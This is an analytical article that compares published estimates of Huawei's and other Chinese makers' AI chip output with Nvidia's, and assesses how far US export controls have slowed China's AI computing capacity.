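In 2026 the gap exists because Huawei lacks memory. By 2028 CXMT will have expanded and improved its yields, and the gap will instead come from Nvidia pairing each gigabyte of memory with nine times as much arithmetic performance, thanks to denser transistors and larger packages. Huawei does better when measured by memory bandwidth, because its chips have a lot of bandwidth relative to their arithmetic performance, but Nvidia still leads by a factor of 71 in 2026 and 32 in 2028.

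The ninefold lead depends heavily on how much memory Nvidia's Rubin Ultra will have. Epoch AI assumes 256 GB, although early reports gave a terabyte and more recent ones as little as 192 GB. If that doubled to 512 GB and nothing else changed, the same memory supply would be enough for half as many chips, and Nvidia's lead in output would fall from about 100 times to about 50. Epoch AI also assumes that memory will remain Huawei's scarcest input until 2028. If logic dies or packaging ran short first, Huawei would make fewer chips than Epoch AI projects.

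Smuggling HBM would raise Huawei's output but still leave it far below Nvidia's. Epoch AI considered a case in which Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese suppliers, which would cost more than $40 billion. Huawei's output would then rise to about 11 million H100e, or 11 percent of Nvidia's.

In the most favourable scenario for Huawei, Chinese firms process 2 million DRAM wafers a month in 2030, well above one forecast of 1.4 million, and use 30 percent of them for HBM. That would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100e a year, or 12 to 18 percent of Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's output in 2028. Epoch AI calls this a rough calculation, partly because it has to guess the specifications of a chip that Huawei hasn't described.

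China could remain far behind Nvidia and still meet its official 2030 computing target. Reaching it requires about 1.7 million H100e a year, and the optimistic scenario would produce more than the entire target stock of 9.9 million in a single year. Even the one million H100e that Epoch AI projects for 2028 would cover more than half of the annual requirement, before counting other Chinese chip designers, Ascends with slower memory, or imports.

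### What clusters and software can recover

Huawei also tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due at the end of 2026, links 8,192 Ascend 950s, equivalent to about 4,100 H100e based on their specifications. A successor planned for late 2027 would link 15,488 chips.

In Nvidia's Blackwell racks, all 72 chips can send data to one another at 900 GB/s at the same time. Outside the rack, the rate falls to 100 GB/s per chip. Huawei's SuperPoD instead has several levels, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full system. Each chip can put about 1 TB/s into this network, but data for a distant chip passes through links that many others share. Huawei hasn't published measurements of how much data gets through when all the chips are communicating, so Epoch AI can't judge how well the system will compete.

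Mixture-of-experts models suit this design. They consist of many sub-networks, or experts, and use only a few for each piece of text. If engineers spread the experts over thousands of chips, each chip stores less and reads less from memory, which helps when individual chips are slow. The software then has to arrange the work so that most data moves between neighbouring chips.

Huawei's software is improving, at least for running models. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers couldn't complete a training run. But DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Ascend chips before releasing it in April 2026, and Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek's own infrastructure runs on them. Running a finished model is easier than training one because it needs far less coordination between chips and a failure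 interrupts much less work.

Better networks and software only reduce the time that chips spend waiting, so they can't push a system past the combined peak rate of its chips. Even if Huawei's chips ran at an impossible 100 percent of their peak and Nvidia's at 40 percent, Nvidia's 26-fold lead in 2026 output would still be about tenfold in useful work. Large systems of weak chips also use a lot of electricity. The CloudMatrix 384 draws nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system.

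### Whether SMIC has wafers to spare

Controls on lithography may matter less than the density figures suggest if SMIC has ample wafer capacity. Patel and colleagues argued in 2025 that SMIC would soon stop being the bottleneck. They forecast that it would be able to produce 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and that Ascend production would need at most 20,000 a month.

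The yield calculation supports them. At 25 chips per wafer, 20,000 wafers a month would supply 6 million Ascend 950s a year before packaging losses, four times Epoch AI's estimate for all Ascends in 2026. With twice the defect density, the same wafers would still supply about 2 million. The capacity figure may be too high, since Tom's Hardware describes a plan to increase capacity fivefold to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of about 20,000. Phone processors also compete for these wafers. Even so, it's hard to find assumptions under which SMIC couldn't supply the 320,000 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate.

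Spare logic dies don't add any computing capacity until Huawei can package them with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Patel and colleagues calculated that SMIC and Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if there were enough HBM for all the logic dies, but forecast that they would make 300,000. By that estimate, importing HBM would have raised China's 2026 output far more than importing scanners.

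The 950PR fits this account less well, because it needs no HBM and is still in short supply. Tom's Hardware reports that the planned 750,000 will not meet demand and that prices have risen by about 20 percent. Huawei would presumably make more if it had plenty of both wafers and LPDDR. CXMT may be selling its LPDDR elsewhere, but a shortage of wafers from SMIC is more likely, because N+3 is a new process and any chip due by December had to enter the plant by about April. Logic production may therefore already limit the cheaper Ascends, while HBM limits the best ones.

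Logic will probably become scarcer as CXMT expands its memory production. Huawei could respond to Nvidia's growing lead in compute per gigabyte by putting more logic beside each stack of memory, but Epoch AI notes that this could shift the bottleneck to SMIC's wafers. The scanners SMIC can buy in 2026 and 2027 will therefore affect China's chip output more from about 2028 than they do now.

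## Why estimates of China's chip output differ

Huawei doesn't disclose how many Ascend chips it makes. Published estimates for 2025 run from 200,000 or fewer to a million. US officials gave Congress a low figure in June 2025, then relied on a far higher forecast six months later when they let Nvidia sell better chips to China. Much of the gap disappears when all the estimates are for finished chips. On that basis, most put Huawei's 2025 output at 700,000 to 800,000, although much of the silicon in those chips came from Taiwan.

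### The published figures

The lowest estimate came from the US government. On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House subcommittee that Huawei's Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000", as quoted by Colaco. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) gives the same figure. The Wire China attributes the estimate to Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee's hearing notice, *Bureau of Industry and Security FY26 Budget* (2025), lists Kessler as the witness.

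Three months later, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated 805,000 chips for the same year and called 200,000 "significantly off the mark". Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* gives figures that Bloomberg obtained from people familiar with Huawei's plans. 3dtested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* includes JP Morgan's forecast, and Epoch AI lists several others, including one from the brokerage Bernstein. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, sets out a middle and a high scenario. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026) reports IDC's count of shipments, made after the year had ended. The Wire China reviewed Nvidia's own compilation, which the company gave to the US government.

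| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | What it counts, and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler, June 2025 | – | 200,000 or fewer | – | "Production capacity"; no published method |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 507,000 | 805,000 | about 300,000 | Finished chips; model of die and memory supply, assuming no smuggled memory in 2026 |
| Bloomberg, September 2025 | – | about 300,000 910Cs; up to 1 million dies | 600,000 910Cs; up to 1.6 million dies | Huawei's plans, including dies in stock |
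| JP Morgan, 2025 | – | 600,000–650,000 dies | 800,000–850,000 dies | Large dies from Chinese plants, counted when the wafer starts |
| Bernstein | 450,000 | 700,000 | – | Chips; no published model |
| Nvidia, 2025 | 200,000–450,000 | 1 million | – | Sales; compiled from other people's estimates |
| McGuire, December 2025 | – | 400,000 (high case 800,000) | 1 million (high case 2 million) | Chips; scenarios |
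| IDC, April 2026 | – | 812,000 | – | Cards shipped |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 450,000 | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Chips; other analysts' figures to 2025, memory supply for 2026 |

Most of the estimates that agree on 800,000 for 2025 share sources, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Epoch AI weighs other analysts' numbers for that year and relies most on SemiAnalysis, which gives the most detail. ChinaTalk takes its Huawei counts from Epoch AI, and Nvidia's compilation cites SemiAnalysis. IDC's figure seems to be the only independent one, and it is within 1 percent of 800,000.

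Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips for 2026 matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expects to ship. But half of Epoch AI's total is Huawei's goal of 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Both figures are therefore partly based on what Huawei hopes to do.

In December 2025 McGuire described 800,000 chips for that year as a very aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimate. But SemiAnalysis had published an estimate of 805,000 in September. McGuire attributes to SemiAnalysis an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, which looks like the firm's forecast for 2026. Within months 800,000 was Epoch AI's median estimate. McGuire's 800,000 chips were all 910Cs, worth about 630,000 H100e, while Epoch AI's include 200,000 of the weaker 910B and are worth 530,000 H100e. That is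 still much closer to McGuire's aggressive case than to McGuire's middle case, which was worth about 316,000 H100e.

### Dies, chips and dates

Bloomberg's 1.6 million for 2026 and Epoch AI's 1.5 million look almost identical, but Bloomberg's figure is in dies. Huawei planned 600,000 910Cs with two dies each and 100,000 of a new chip with four:

600,000 × 2 + 100,000 × 4 = 1.6 million dies

That makes 700,000 finished chips, less than half of Epoch AI's number. The 2025 figures work the same way. About 300,000 910Cs use 600,000 of the "up to 1 million" dies, leaving enough for 400,000 of the single-die 910B. The total is again 700,000 chips, the same as Bernstein's.

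JP Morgan's forecast is easy to misread for the same reason. It counts dies, and each 910C uses two, so 850,000 dies make at most 425,000 910Cs. The article on 3dtested treats the forecast's die counts as close to the number of finished processors.

JP Morgan also counts a die when its wafer enters the plant, about eight months before the chip is finished. If SMIC started wafers at an even rate through 2025, two thirds of that year's dies would end up in chips finished in 2026. A forecaster who counts finished chips and one who counts wafer starts can therefore publish different numbers for the same year even if they make the same assumptions about the factory's production.

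The gap between chips made and chips sold is probably small for Huawei, because customers are waiting for its chips. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei admitted in September that supply could not keep up with demand. But Huawei also keeps some chips. In 2025 it told customers it could sell them 200,000 910Cs, while reserving about 100,000 for its own cloud business and possibly some state-linked projects. An estimate based on customers' orders would miss the reserved chips. Kessler's figure equals the number Huawei offered its customers, which may be a coincidence.

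### The dies from Taiwan

Patel and colleagues count more than 2.9 million Ascend dies that Huawei got from TSMC in violation of the export controls. Huawei bought the wafers through a Chinese company, Sophgo, and Epoch AI puts the purchase at roughly $500 million. The two figures are consistent, because at 80 dies per wafer and a 60 percent yield, 2.9 million good dies would take about 60,000 wafers. That works out to about $8,300 per wafer, a plausible price for TSMC's 7-nanometre process. The House Select Committee on China (2025) refers to nearly three million "chips", but each 910C contains two dies, so that many dies would make only half as many 910Cs.

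This stock could have supplied nearly everything Huawei shipped. SemiAnalysis's counts for 2024 and 2025 imply about 610,000 910Bs and 700,000 910Cs:

(610,000 × 1 + 700,000 × 2) ÷ 0.8 ≈ 2.5 million dies

Dividing by 0.8 accounts for Epoch AI's assumption that a fifth of packages fail. So 2.9 million Taiwanese dies were enough for every Ascend in both years, even if SMIC had made none. Patel and colleagues believe SMIC's dies went into these chips as well, and expected the stock to last until about mid-2026. Either way, a high count of finished Ascends up to 2025 is poor evidence of what Chinese plants can produce. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, made the same point to The Wire China by asking why Huawei would have gone to TSMC if it could make that many chips at home.

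A teardown that the Select Committee credits to TechInsights found TSMC dies in a 910C. McGuire goes further and suggests that TSMC may have made almost all the 910Bs and 910Cs. A teardown can't establish this, because it identifies only who made the parts in the samples examined. Huawei could have been putting SMIC dies in other packages in the same month.

The Taiwanese dies may also explain Kessler's low figure. Epoch AI suggests that the figure covers only chips made entirely within China's supply chain. That could be true of the logic dies, but China made so little high-bandwidth memory in 2025 that the number of Ascends with only Chinese components would have been far below 200,000. Kessler also expected most or all of the 200,000 to go to companies in China, which suggests that the figure was a forecast of actual deliveries.

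If the 200,000 figure was meant to count all the Ascends Huawei sold, Huawei's revenue makes it look much too low. Wu's Financial Times report, *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to hit ~$12B in 2026*, gives AI chip revenue of $7.5 billion for 2025. With 200,000 chips, that would be $37,500 each, well above the roughly $25,000 that Nvidia received for an H100. With 800,000, it would be about $9,400 each, close to the $8,500 that Epoch AI calculates for Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer. Some of the revenue may come from servers and networking, so this method can't distinguish 600,000 chips from 800,000.

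### From wafers to finished chips

Now that the Taiwanese stock is running out, Huawei's output depends much more on SMIC. Suppose Huawei made only 910Cs and had all the memory it wanted. Its output in a year would be:

chips = wafers per month × 12 × share for Ascend × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip × share of packages that work

A wafer holds about 80 dies of this size, and each chip needs two. The last column of the table shows the effect of changing one input at a time while holding the others at their middle values.

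| Input | Low | Middle | High | Chips per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC's advanced wafers per month | 20,000 | 30,000 | 45,000 | 670,000 to 1.5 million |
| Share of them for Ascend | 10% | 25% | 50% | 400,000 to 2 million |
| Die yield | 18% | 35% | 50% | 520,000 to 1.4 million |
| Packages that work | 70% | 80% | 90% | 880,000 to 1.1 million |
| All inputs together | 120,000 | 1 million | 4.9 million | – |

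The high wafer figure is SemiAnalysis's for the end of 2025. The low yield comes from the defect density in Epoch AI's illustration. It is close to the 20 percent that Bloomberg reported for Cambricon's largest dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. The shares for Ascend and most of the middle values are guesses.

The low and high results differ by a factor of 40. The low result is even below Kessler's limit, and the high one is near Patel and colleagues' estimate of 5 million for 2026, which assumes plentiful memory.

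The share of wafers used for Ascend chips changes the estimate most, by a factor of five. It is also the hardest input for outsiders to observe, because even a full list of SMIC's machines would not show what the company makes with them. Patel and colleagues say that SMIC gave Ascend a fairly low share in 2025 because phone processors were better business, but that this could change quickly. Other Chinese phone makers can still buy from TSMC, and Patel and colleagues believe Huawei gets its network switches and data-centre processors there too, through shell companies. The Select Committee cites a Wall Street Journal report from November 2025 that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's capacity in Huawei's favour.

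Estimates that count only SMIC's wafers may also miss some output. TrendForce's *China Reportedly to Triple AI Chip Output Next Year* (2025), citing the Financial Times, says one plant for Huawei's AI chips is due to start by the end of 2025 and two more in 2026. Patel and colleagues cite reports that these plants' combined output could exceed SMIC's. Huawei denies planning its own plants, and Bloomberg's sources thought tripling national output in a year was unrealistic.

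Estimates can also differ because they use capacity figures from different dates. Capacity forecasts usually give the level at the end of a year, but with an eight-month delay, chips finished in 2026 began as wafers between about May 2025 and April 2026. An analyst who used SemiAnalysis's figure of 60,000 wafers for the end of 2026, instead of its figure of 45,000 for the end of 2025, would overstate 2026 output by about a third.

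Chip design also has a large effect. With the Ascend 950's smaller dies, the middle result rises from 1 million chips to 2.7 million, though computing capacity rises by only about 75 percent.

The same arithmetic reveals an error in the SemiAnalysis article. Patel and colleagues write that SMIC needs at most 20,000 wafers a month "to produce millions of Ascend die per month". But 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size, so even a plant with no defects couldn't make 2 million a month. At yields of 18 to 50 percent, a plant would make 290,000 to 800,000 a month, or about 3.5 to 9.6 million a year. "Per month" is almost certainly a mistake for "per year", and 3dtested's article gives the output as several million chips annually.

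That article repeats a second SemiAnalysis claim that fails the same test. The claim is that Huawei would get over 5 million dies in the last quarter of 2026 from half of SMIC's capacity, at a yield below 50 percent. Half of 60,000 wafers a month for three months is 90,000 wafers, which would give 3.6 million dies at a 50 percent yield. Reaching 5 million would require a yield of about 70 percent.

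### The other Chinese makers

Nine other designers ship meaningful numbers of AI chips. In April 2026, ChinaTalk added up their sales to date, though its counts for some smaller designers stop at about June 2025. IDC's figures cover only 2025, and we calculated those for Hygon, MetaX and Iluvatar from their percentage shares.

| Maker | ChinaTalk: chips to date | H100e | IDC: cards shipped in 2025 |
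|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1,250,000 | 701,000 | 812,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 70,500 | 265,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 25,800 | 116,000 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 | 116,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 | about 82,000 |
| Enflame | 80,000 | 15,000 | – |
| Iluvatar | 53,000 | 9,600 | about 50,000 |
| Moore Threads | 25,000 | 3,750 | – |
| MetaX | 25,000 | 6,100 | about 66,000 |
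| Biren | 12,000 | 2,300 | – |

The nine makers other than Huawei account for almost half of the chips but less than a quarter of the computing capacity, so the total depends mainly on Huawei. ChinaTalk's figure for MetaX is clearly out of date, since the company shipped more than twice as many chips in 2025 alone, according to IDC. But doubling ChinaTalk's counts for all five of the smallest makers would raise the national total of 904,000 H100e by only 4 percent.

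Chinese plants did not make all of these Chinese-designed chips. According to 3dtested's article, virtually every Chinese AI chip designer has used TSMC at some point. Those that can still use TSMC order simpler chips made on an older process.

### Accounts, prospectuses and market trackers

Company accounts are the best evidence on unit numbers. Cambricon's annual report for 2025 lists 127,673 chips made and 117,436 sold. From the sales figure, Epoch AI subtracts about 7,200 cheap chips meant for use outside data centres, which leaves about 110,000 units of the Siyuan 590, Cambricon's main AI chip. IDC's figure of 116,000 is close to that.

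JP Morgan, by contrast, had expected Cambricon to get 25,000 to 30,000 large chips from SMIC in 2025, less than a quarter of what the company made. Cambricon may have used dies from earlier stock, but it is more likely that the forecast was wrong. The bank's forecast for Huawei is at least as doubtful, and Huawei publishes no unit count to check it against.

Even company accounts require some interpretation. Epoch AI calculates from Cambricon's growth rates that the company made about 25,000 chips in 2024 and sold about 39,000. It treats the 25,000 as Siyuan 590s and the other 14,000 as cheap chips, although the production total should include both kinds. ByteDance reportedly bought about 20,000 Siyuan 590s that year, which would be 80 percent of 25,000. This supports the estimate, because Cambricon's largest customer, widely thought to be ByteDance, provided 79 percent of its revenue.

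A prospectus gives similar detail about a company that is about to sell shares, and ChinaTalk expects upcoming prospectuses to improve its counts. The figures are usually some months old when they are published. Neither kind of document helps much with Huawei, which has no listed shares, or with T-Head, which is part of Alibaba.

Market trackers cover all chipmakers but count different products. IDC estimates that Chinese makers shipped 1.65 million cards in 2025. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026) forecasts shipments of 2.123 million in 2026, an increase of 136 percent, which implies only about 900,000 in 2025. DIGITIMES counts only "high-end cloud" chips, while IDC's category seems very broad. IDC estimates that Nvidia shipped 2.2 million cards to China in 2025, but ChinaTalk puts China's total purchases of Nvidia's H20 at 1.5 million across all years, and H20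 sales largely stopped in April 2025. IDC must therefore be including weaker graphics cards, smuggled chips or both, and its Chinese total may also include some less powerful cards. This makes a tracker more useful for following one category over time than for estimating a national total.

Orders and targets are the weakest evidence of chip output. Invest in China's *Chinese AI chips gain huge traction in market* lists makers that have passed 10,000 units in "order shipments", which could include chips not yet delivered. Cambricon's target of 500,000 chips in 2026 would require almost four times its 2025 output, on a process where most of its large dies fail.

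For Huawei in 2026, the trackers and the revenue figures both suggest a total slightly below Epoch AI's estimate. DIGITIMES expects Huawei to take more than half of the domestic market, which would be at least 1.06 million chips if "domestic market" means shipments by Chinese makers. According to the Financial Times report, Huawei expects $12 billion of AI chip revenue, enough for 1.3 million chips at the 2025 average price. A cheaper mix of chips would raise that number, and the reported price rises would lower it. A range of 1.1 to 1.5 million seems reasonable until someone publishes a count made after the year ends.

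### What the conversion to H100-equivalents adds

An estimate of computing capacity can be wrong even when the chip count is accurate, because performance varies between versions of the same chip. Huawei's 910B ranges from 280 to 400 trillion FP16 operations a second, or 0.28 to 0.40 H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI samples from that range and from its range of unit counts. Its estimate for Huawei is 180,000 H100e in 2024 (90 percent interval 130,000 to 240,000) and 530,000 in 2025 (450,000 to 620,000).

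The mix of chip models can affect an estimate of computing capacity more than the number of chips does. SemiAnalysis's chip count for 2025 is only 15 percent higher than Bernstein's, but it includes 653,000 of the stronger 910C, compared with Bernstein's 350,000. If a 910B counts as 0.34 H100 equivalents (H100e) and a 910C as 0.79, the totals are about 570,000 H100e for SemiAnalysis and 400,000 for Bernstein, a difference of more than 40 percent.

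Smaller makers' specifications are even less certain. Three published ratings for the Siyuan 590 convert to 0.26, 0.28 and 0.35 H100e. ChinaTalk's figures for T-Head and Moore Threads both work out to exactly 0.15 H100e per chip, which looks like a rounded assumption. If T-Head's chips performed twice as well as that, ChinaTalk's domestic total would be 8 percent higher.

All of these ratings are peak rates. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that a 910C delivers 60 percent of an H100's performance, compared with 79 percent by peak rating. At 60 percent, Epoch AI's estimate of 600,000 910C chips for 2025 would equal 360,000 H100s instead of 474,000.

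### Who benefits from a high or a low number

Nvidia benefits from high estimates of Huawei's output because they support its argument that the controls only hand the Chinese market to a rival. In its report to the US government, Nvidia said that Huawei had "the flexibility to satisfy global AI chip demand". The report used other people's estimates, did no new modelling and, according to The Wire China, did not mention how much weaker Huawei's chips are.

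The White House also used a high estimate when it approved the H200. Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports* cites a Bloomberg report that officials thought Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. Memory supply alone rules this out, because two million 910Cs would need 16 million memory stacks, more than China's foreign stockpile had ever held. The Select Committee's chairman, who opposed the sale, wrote to the Commerce Department to ask for the analysis behind the decision. His letter is also slanted, since in it he doubts that China could make the 910C at scale "or even at all".

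McGuire helped design the controls and wants to keep them, and a low estimate supports that position. But McGuire still found Huawei far behind Nvidia when using twice the middle estimate, so that conclusion doesn't depend on the low estimate. SemiAnalysis favours tighter controls on memory and sells data on the industry. Its high estimate for 2025 and low forecast for 2026 both support its case that Huawei depends on foreign memory to keep producing chips.

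Huawei's interest in how its output is reported depends on the audience, because high figures attract customers but also give Washington more reason to tighten the rules. In June 2025, Chinese state media quoted its chief executive as saying that the United States exaggerated Huawei's achievements, according to a Reuters story that the Select Committee cites. By autumn 2026, Eric Xu, another Huawei leader, was claiming that Ascend chips outsold Nvidia's in China, though the company conceded that data on Nvidia's share were hard to collect, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026).

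## How far the controls have slowed China's growth

The Chinese government reported 146 percent more AI capacity in September 2026 than a year earlier. Growth that fast shows that the export controls did not stop China from expanding. But people who say the controls "slowed China" may instead mean that China's capacity is smaller than it would have been without them, or that the United States has pulled further ahead.

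A country's official growth rate doesn't show whether export controls have slowed its growth or whether a rival is growing faster, because it describes only that country and only what happened there. Suppose a country would have quadrupled its capacity in a year without controls and only doubles it with them, while a rival triples its own. Officials can accurately announce growth of 100 percent, but the country has half the capacity it would have had, and the ratio of the rival's capacity to its own has grown by half. To test whether the controls have reduced China's capacity, an analyst needs a total for what China has and an estimate of what it would have had without them.

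### The total, counted from supply

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could use about 2.8 million H100e of computing capacity, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The total includes legal purchases, smuggling, domestic production and rented capacity, and about 1.8 million of it is inside China. It equals about a seventh of the world's stock, based on Epoch AI's figure of 20 million.

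ChinaTalk adds up the low estimates to get the bottom of this range and the high estimates to get the top, as it does for its smuggling range. It doesn't subtract chips that have burned out, so the total is slightly too high.

### The total, estimated from demand

In a companion article for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino estimates how many chips China would need for the AI work it does. Corvino starts with inference, the running of finished models. Chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, video generators and surveillance together would need an estimated 237,000 H100e running around the clock.

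Business customers account for the largest part of this, 50,000 H100e. OpenAI has disclosed that about 200 organisations each use more than a trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a year, and about 9,000 use more than 10 billion. At 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour, those customers need at least 41,000 H100e. To get from there to 50,000, Corvino adds rough guesses for OpenAI's American competitors and assumes that Chinese businesses use 40 percent as much as American ones. By comparison, 300 million casual chatbot users need only about 1,000 H100e.

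For training, Corvino begins with the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and raises the figure by half, on the suspicion that Chinese labs understate what they use. Scaling up to the country's other labs, and adding research and failed runs, gives 298 million H100e-hours a year. A training cluster that runs for four months a year at 80 percent utilisation provides 2,336 hours per chip. The calculation is then:

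inference chips: 237,000 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 431,000

training chips: 298 million ÷ 2,336 ≈ 128,000

total stock: (431,000 + 128,000) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

The 0.55 allows for inference chips that are idle at night or between requests. Corvino defines the 0.20 as the share of all the chips China has bought that are in use at a given moment. Dividing the 559,000 chips in the last line by 0.20 counts idle chips twice, because that figure already includes inference chips that are idle at night and training clusters that are unused for eight months a year.

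By Corvino's own definition, the number to divide by 0.20 is the number of chips in use, which is 237,000 for inference plus an average of 34,000 over the year for training. The result is about 1.4 million H100e, half the published figure. The published figure can be right only if four fifths of China's chips are in transit, in reserve or not yet in service. That seems unlikely when chips are scarce enough that unofficial sellers in China ask about four times the legal price for an H200.

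Corvino's estimate and the supply-side count were compared only after both were finished, so neither influenced the other. Their agreement still adds little evidence, because Corvino considers anything from 10 to 30 percent plausible for the final step, and that range moves the answer from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million.

### Counted chips against the official figure

The Chinese government's own total is a better check. CGTN (2026) labels the March 2026 figure as FP16, which makes it about 1.90 million H100e. The official total leaves out chips abroad, so it should be compared with ChinaTalk's count of chips inside China, which is 1.82 million H100e. The two differ by 5 percent. However, most of ChinaTalk's counts stop around the end of 2025, when the official total was 1.61 million H100e, 11 percent below ChinaTalk's count.

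ChinaTalk mostly estimates what sellers shipped, while the ministry reports what operators have installed. The two totals would be unlikely to agree this well if China were hiding or inventing AI capacity on the scale of the whole total. The match also suggests that operators report rates without zero-skipping. If the rates included it, the official total would equal only 0.95 million H100e, less than even the 1.15 million total of ChinaTalk's low estimates for chips in China.

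The official figures for added capacity also fit. The official total rose by about 1 million H100e in the first nine months of 2026. Three quarters of Huawei's expected output for the year would supply 660,000 of that. The remaining 350,000 or so would have come from smaller Chinese designers, smuggled chips and the few H200s that Beijing let in.

None of this confirms the individual parts of the count, because errors in them can cancel out. CSIS's higher estimate of A800 and H800 sales would add about 360,000 H100e. If operators don't report smuggled chips, the official figure should be compared with only legal and domestic chips, which total 1.36 million, and the count would then be far too low. The ministry may also not monitor all capacity directly, since CGTN reports that the national monitoring platform had connected 1.37 million PFLOPS, or 73 percent of the March total. The official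 figure can't be used to test the estimate of rented capacity.

### Whether the gap has widened

Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Each of the top American cloud companies owned more, and the Chinese share had fallen over time. These figures leave out smuggled and rented chips. If a Chinese company stops buying H20s and rents chips in Malaysia instead, its measured share falls even if it has more computing power than before. Some of the decline therefore reflects a change in how China gets its computing power.

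Growth rates also suggest that the gap is widening. World AI capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to a summary of Stanford University's annual AI survey in BestHub's *2026 AI Index*. China's official total grew about 2.5-fold in the year to September 2026. If both rates held, China's share of the world total would shrink by about a quarter each year. However, the rates cover different periods, and the Chinese one has problems around the end of 2025.

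Published estimates put the United States' current AI capacity at five to nine times China's. Parrack (2026) gives nine in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, and Dan Wang gives about seven in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts China at 15 percent of the world total and countries other than China and the United States at 10 percent, which leaves the United States with 75 percent, or five times China's share.

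Most of this disagreement could come from whether China's total includes rented chips. If 75 percent of the world's 20 million H100e is in the United States, the American total is 15 million. That is about eight times the 1.8 million inside China and about five times the 2.8 million that Chinese companies can use. An analyst who compared a fivefold gap from one year with a ninefold gap from the next could report that the gap had widened sharply when only the definition had changed.

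The gap between American and Chinese computing capacity has probably widened since 2022, but it may not keep widening, since the AI Futures Project expects the two countries' shares to stay about the same through 2027. A wider gap alone would be weak evidence of the controls' effect, because American companies have increased their spending enormously and would have pulled ahead of a lower-spending China even if it could buy chips freely.

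The controls can also widen the gap by adding to American computing capacity. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, explains that the H200 and Nvidia's newer B200 use the same memory, with six stacks in each H200 and eight in each B200. When memory is scarce, each H200 made for China deprives other customers of three quarters of a B200, which is 1.7 times the computing power China gains. This trade-off applies only to newly made chips, and IFP found weak evidence that selling H200s already in stock would deprive American buyers.

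### Would China have imported more chips?

The controls made China's computing capacity smaller only if China would have imported far more chips without them, and if Chinese chips, smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad did not make up the difference. It must also be true that a lack of money, electricity or demand would not soon have held China back anyway. A gap in capacity is not enough to show that the controls had this effect.

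Nvidia's sales provide evidence on China's chip imports. China provided 26 percent of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 rules, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), and licensed sales to China provided about 2 percent of the company's data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026. Chinese companies tried to buy more when they could, and by January 2026 they had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s, three times Nvidia's stock.

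Beijing's own restrictions are the best reason to doubt that these orders would have become imports. In autumn 2025 Chinese regulators banned purchases of the H20 and of another cut-down card, the RTX Pro 6000D. In early March 2026 Nvidia reportedly stopped making H200s for China while it waited for Beijing to approve imports, and moved that capacity to its newest chips. It announced a restart within weeks, but in November about 600,000 H200s were reportedly still in Hong Kong. IFP had predicted in October 2025 that Chinese restrictions would be short-lived or narrower if Beijing cared about falling further behind. A year later they still kept out most of the chips that Washington allowed.

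Beijing might not have imposed the same limits without American controls. A government has much more reason to force its companies onto domestic chips after a foreign supplier has cut it off more than once. But China wanted to replace foreign chips well before 2022, so some of the pressure would have existed anyway. Beijing's limits are a strong objection for 2026 but a weak one for the three years after October 2022, when Chinese companies bought nearly every AI chip that Nvidia could legally sell them.

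### Have Chinese chips filled the gap?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Even with aggressive assumptions about Huawei's output, McGuire's paper for CFR puts the share at 5 percent in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. But China would never have bought all of Nvidia's output, so it is better to compare Huawei's production with the part China would have bought. If China still bought 26 percent of the 23 million H100 equivalents that Nvidia will make in 2026, it would receive about 6 million. Huawei's 880,000 would replace about 15 percent of that.

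The supply of advanced memory limits how many good AI chips Huawei can make, so China can't simply make more of them to compensate for their weaker performance. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that it can. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* quotes him on a podcast asking why China can't use four or ten times as many chips, given that it makes 60 percent or more of the world's mainstream ones. But mainstream chips are mostly for cars, appliances and similar products, and the factories that make them can't make AI chips.

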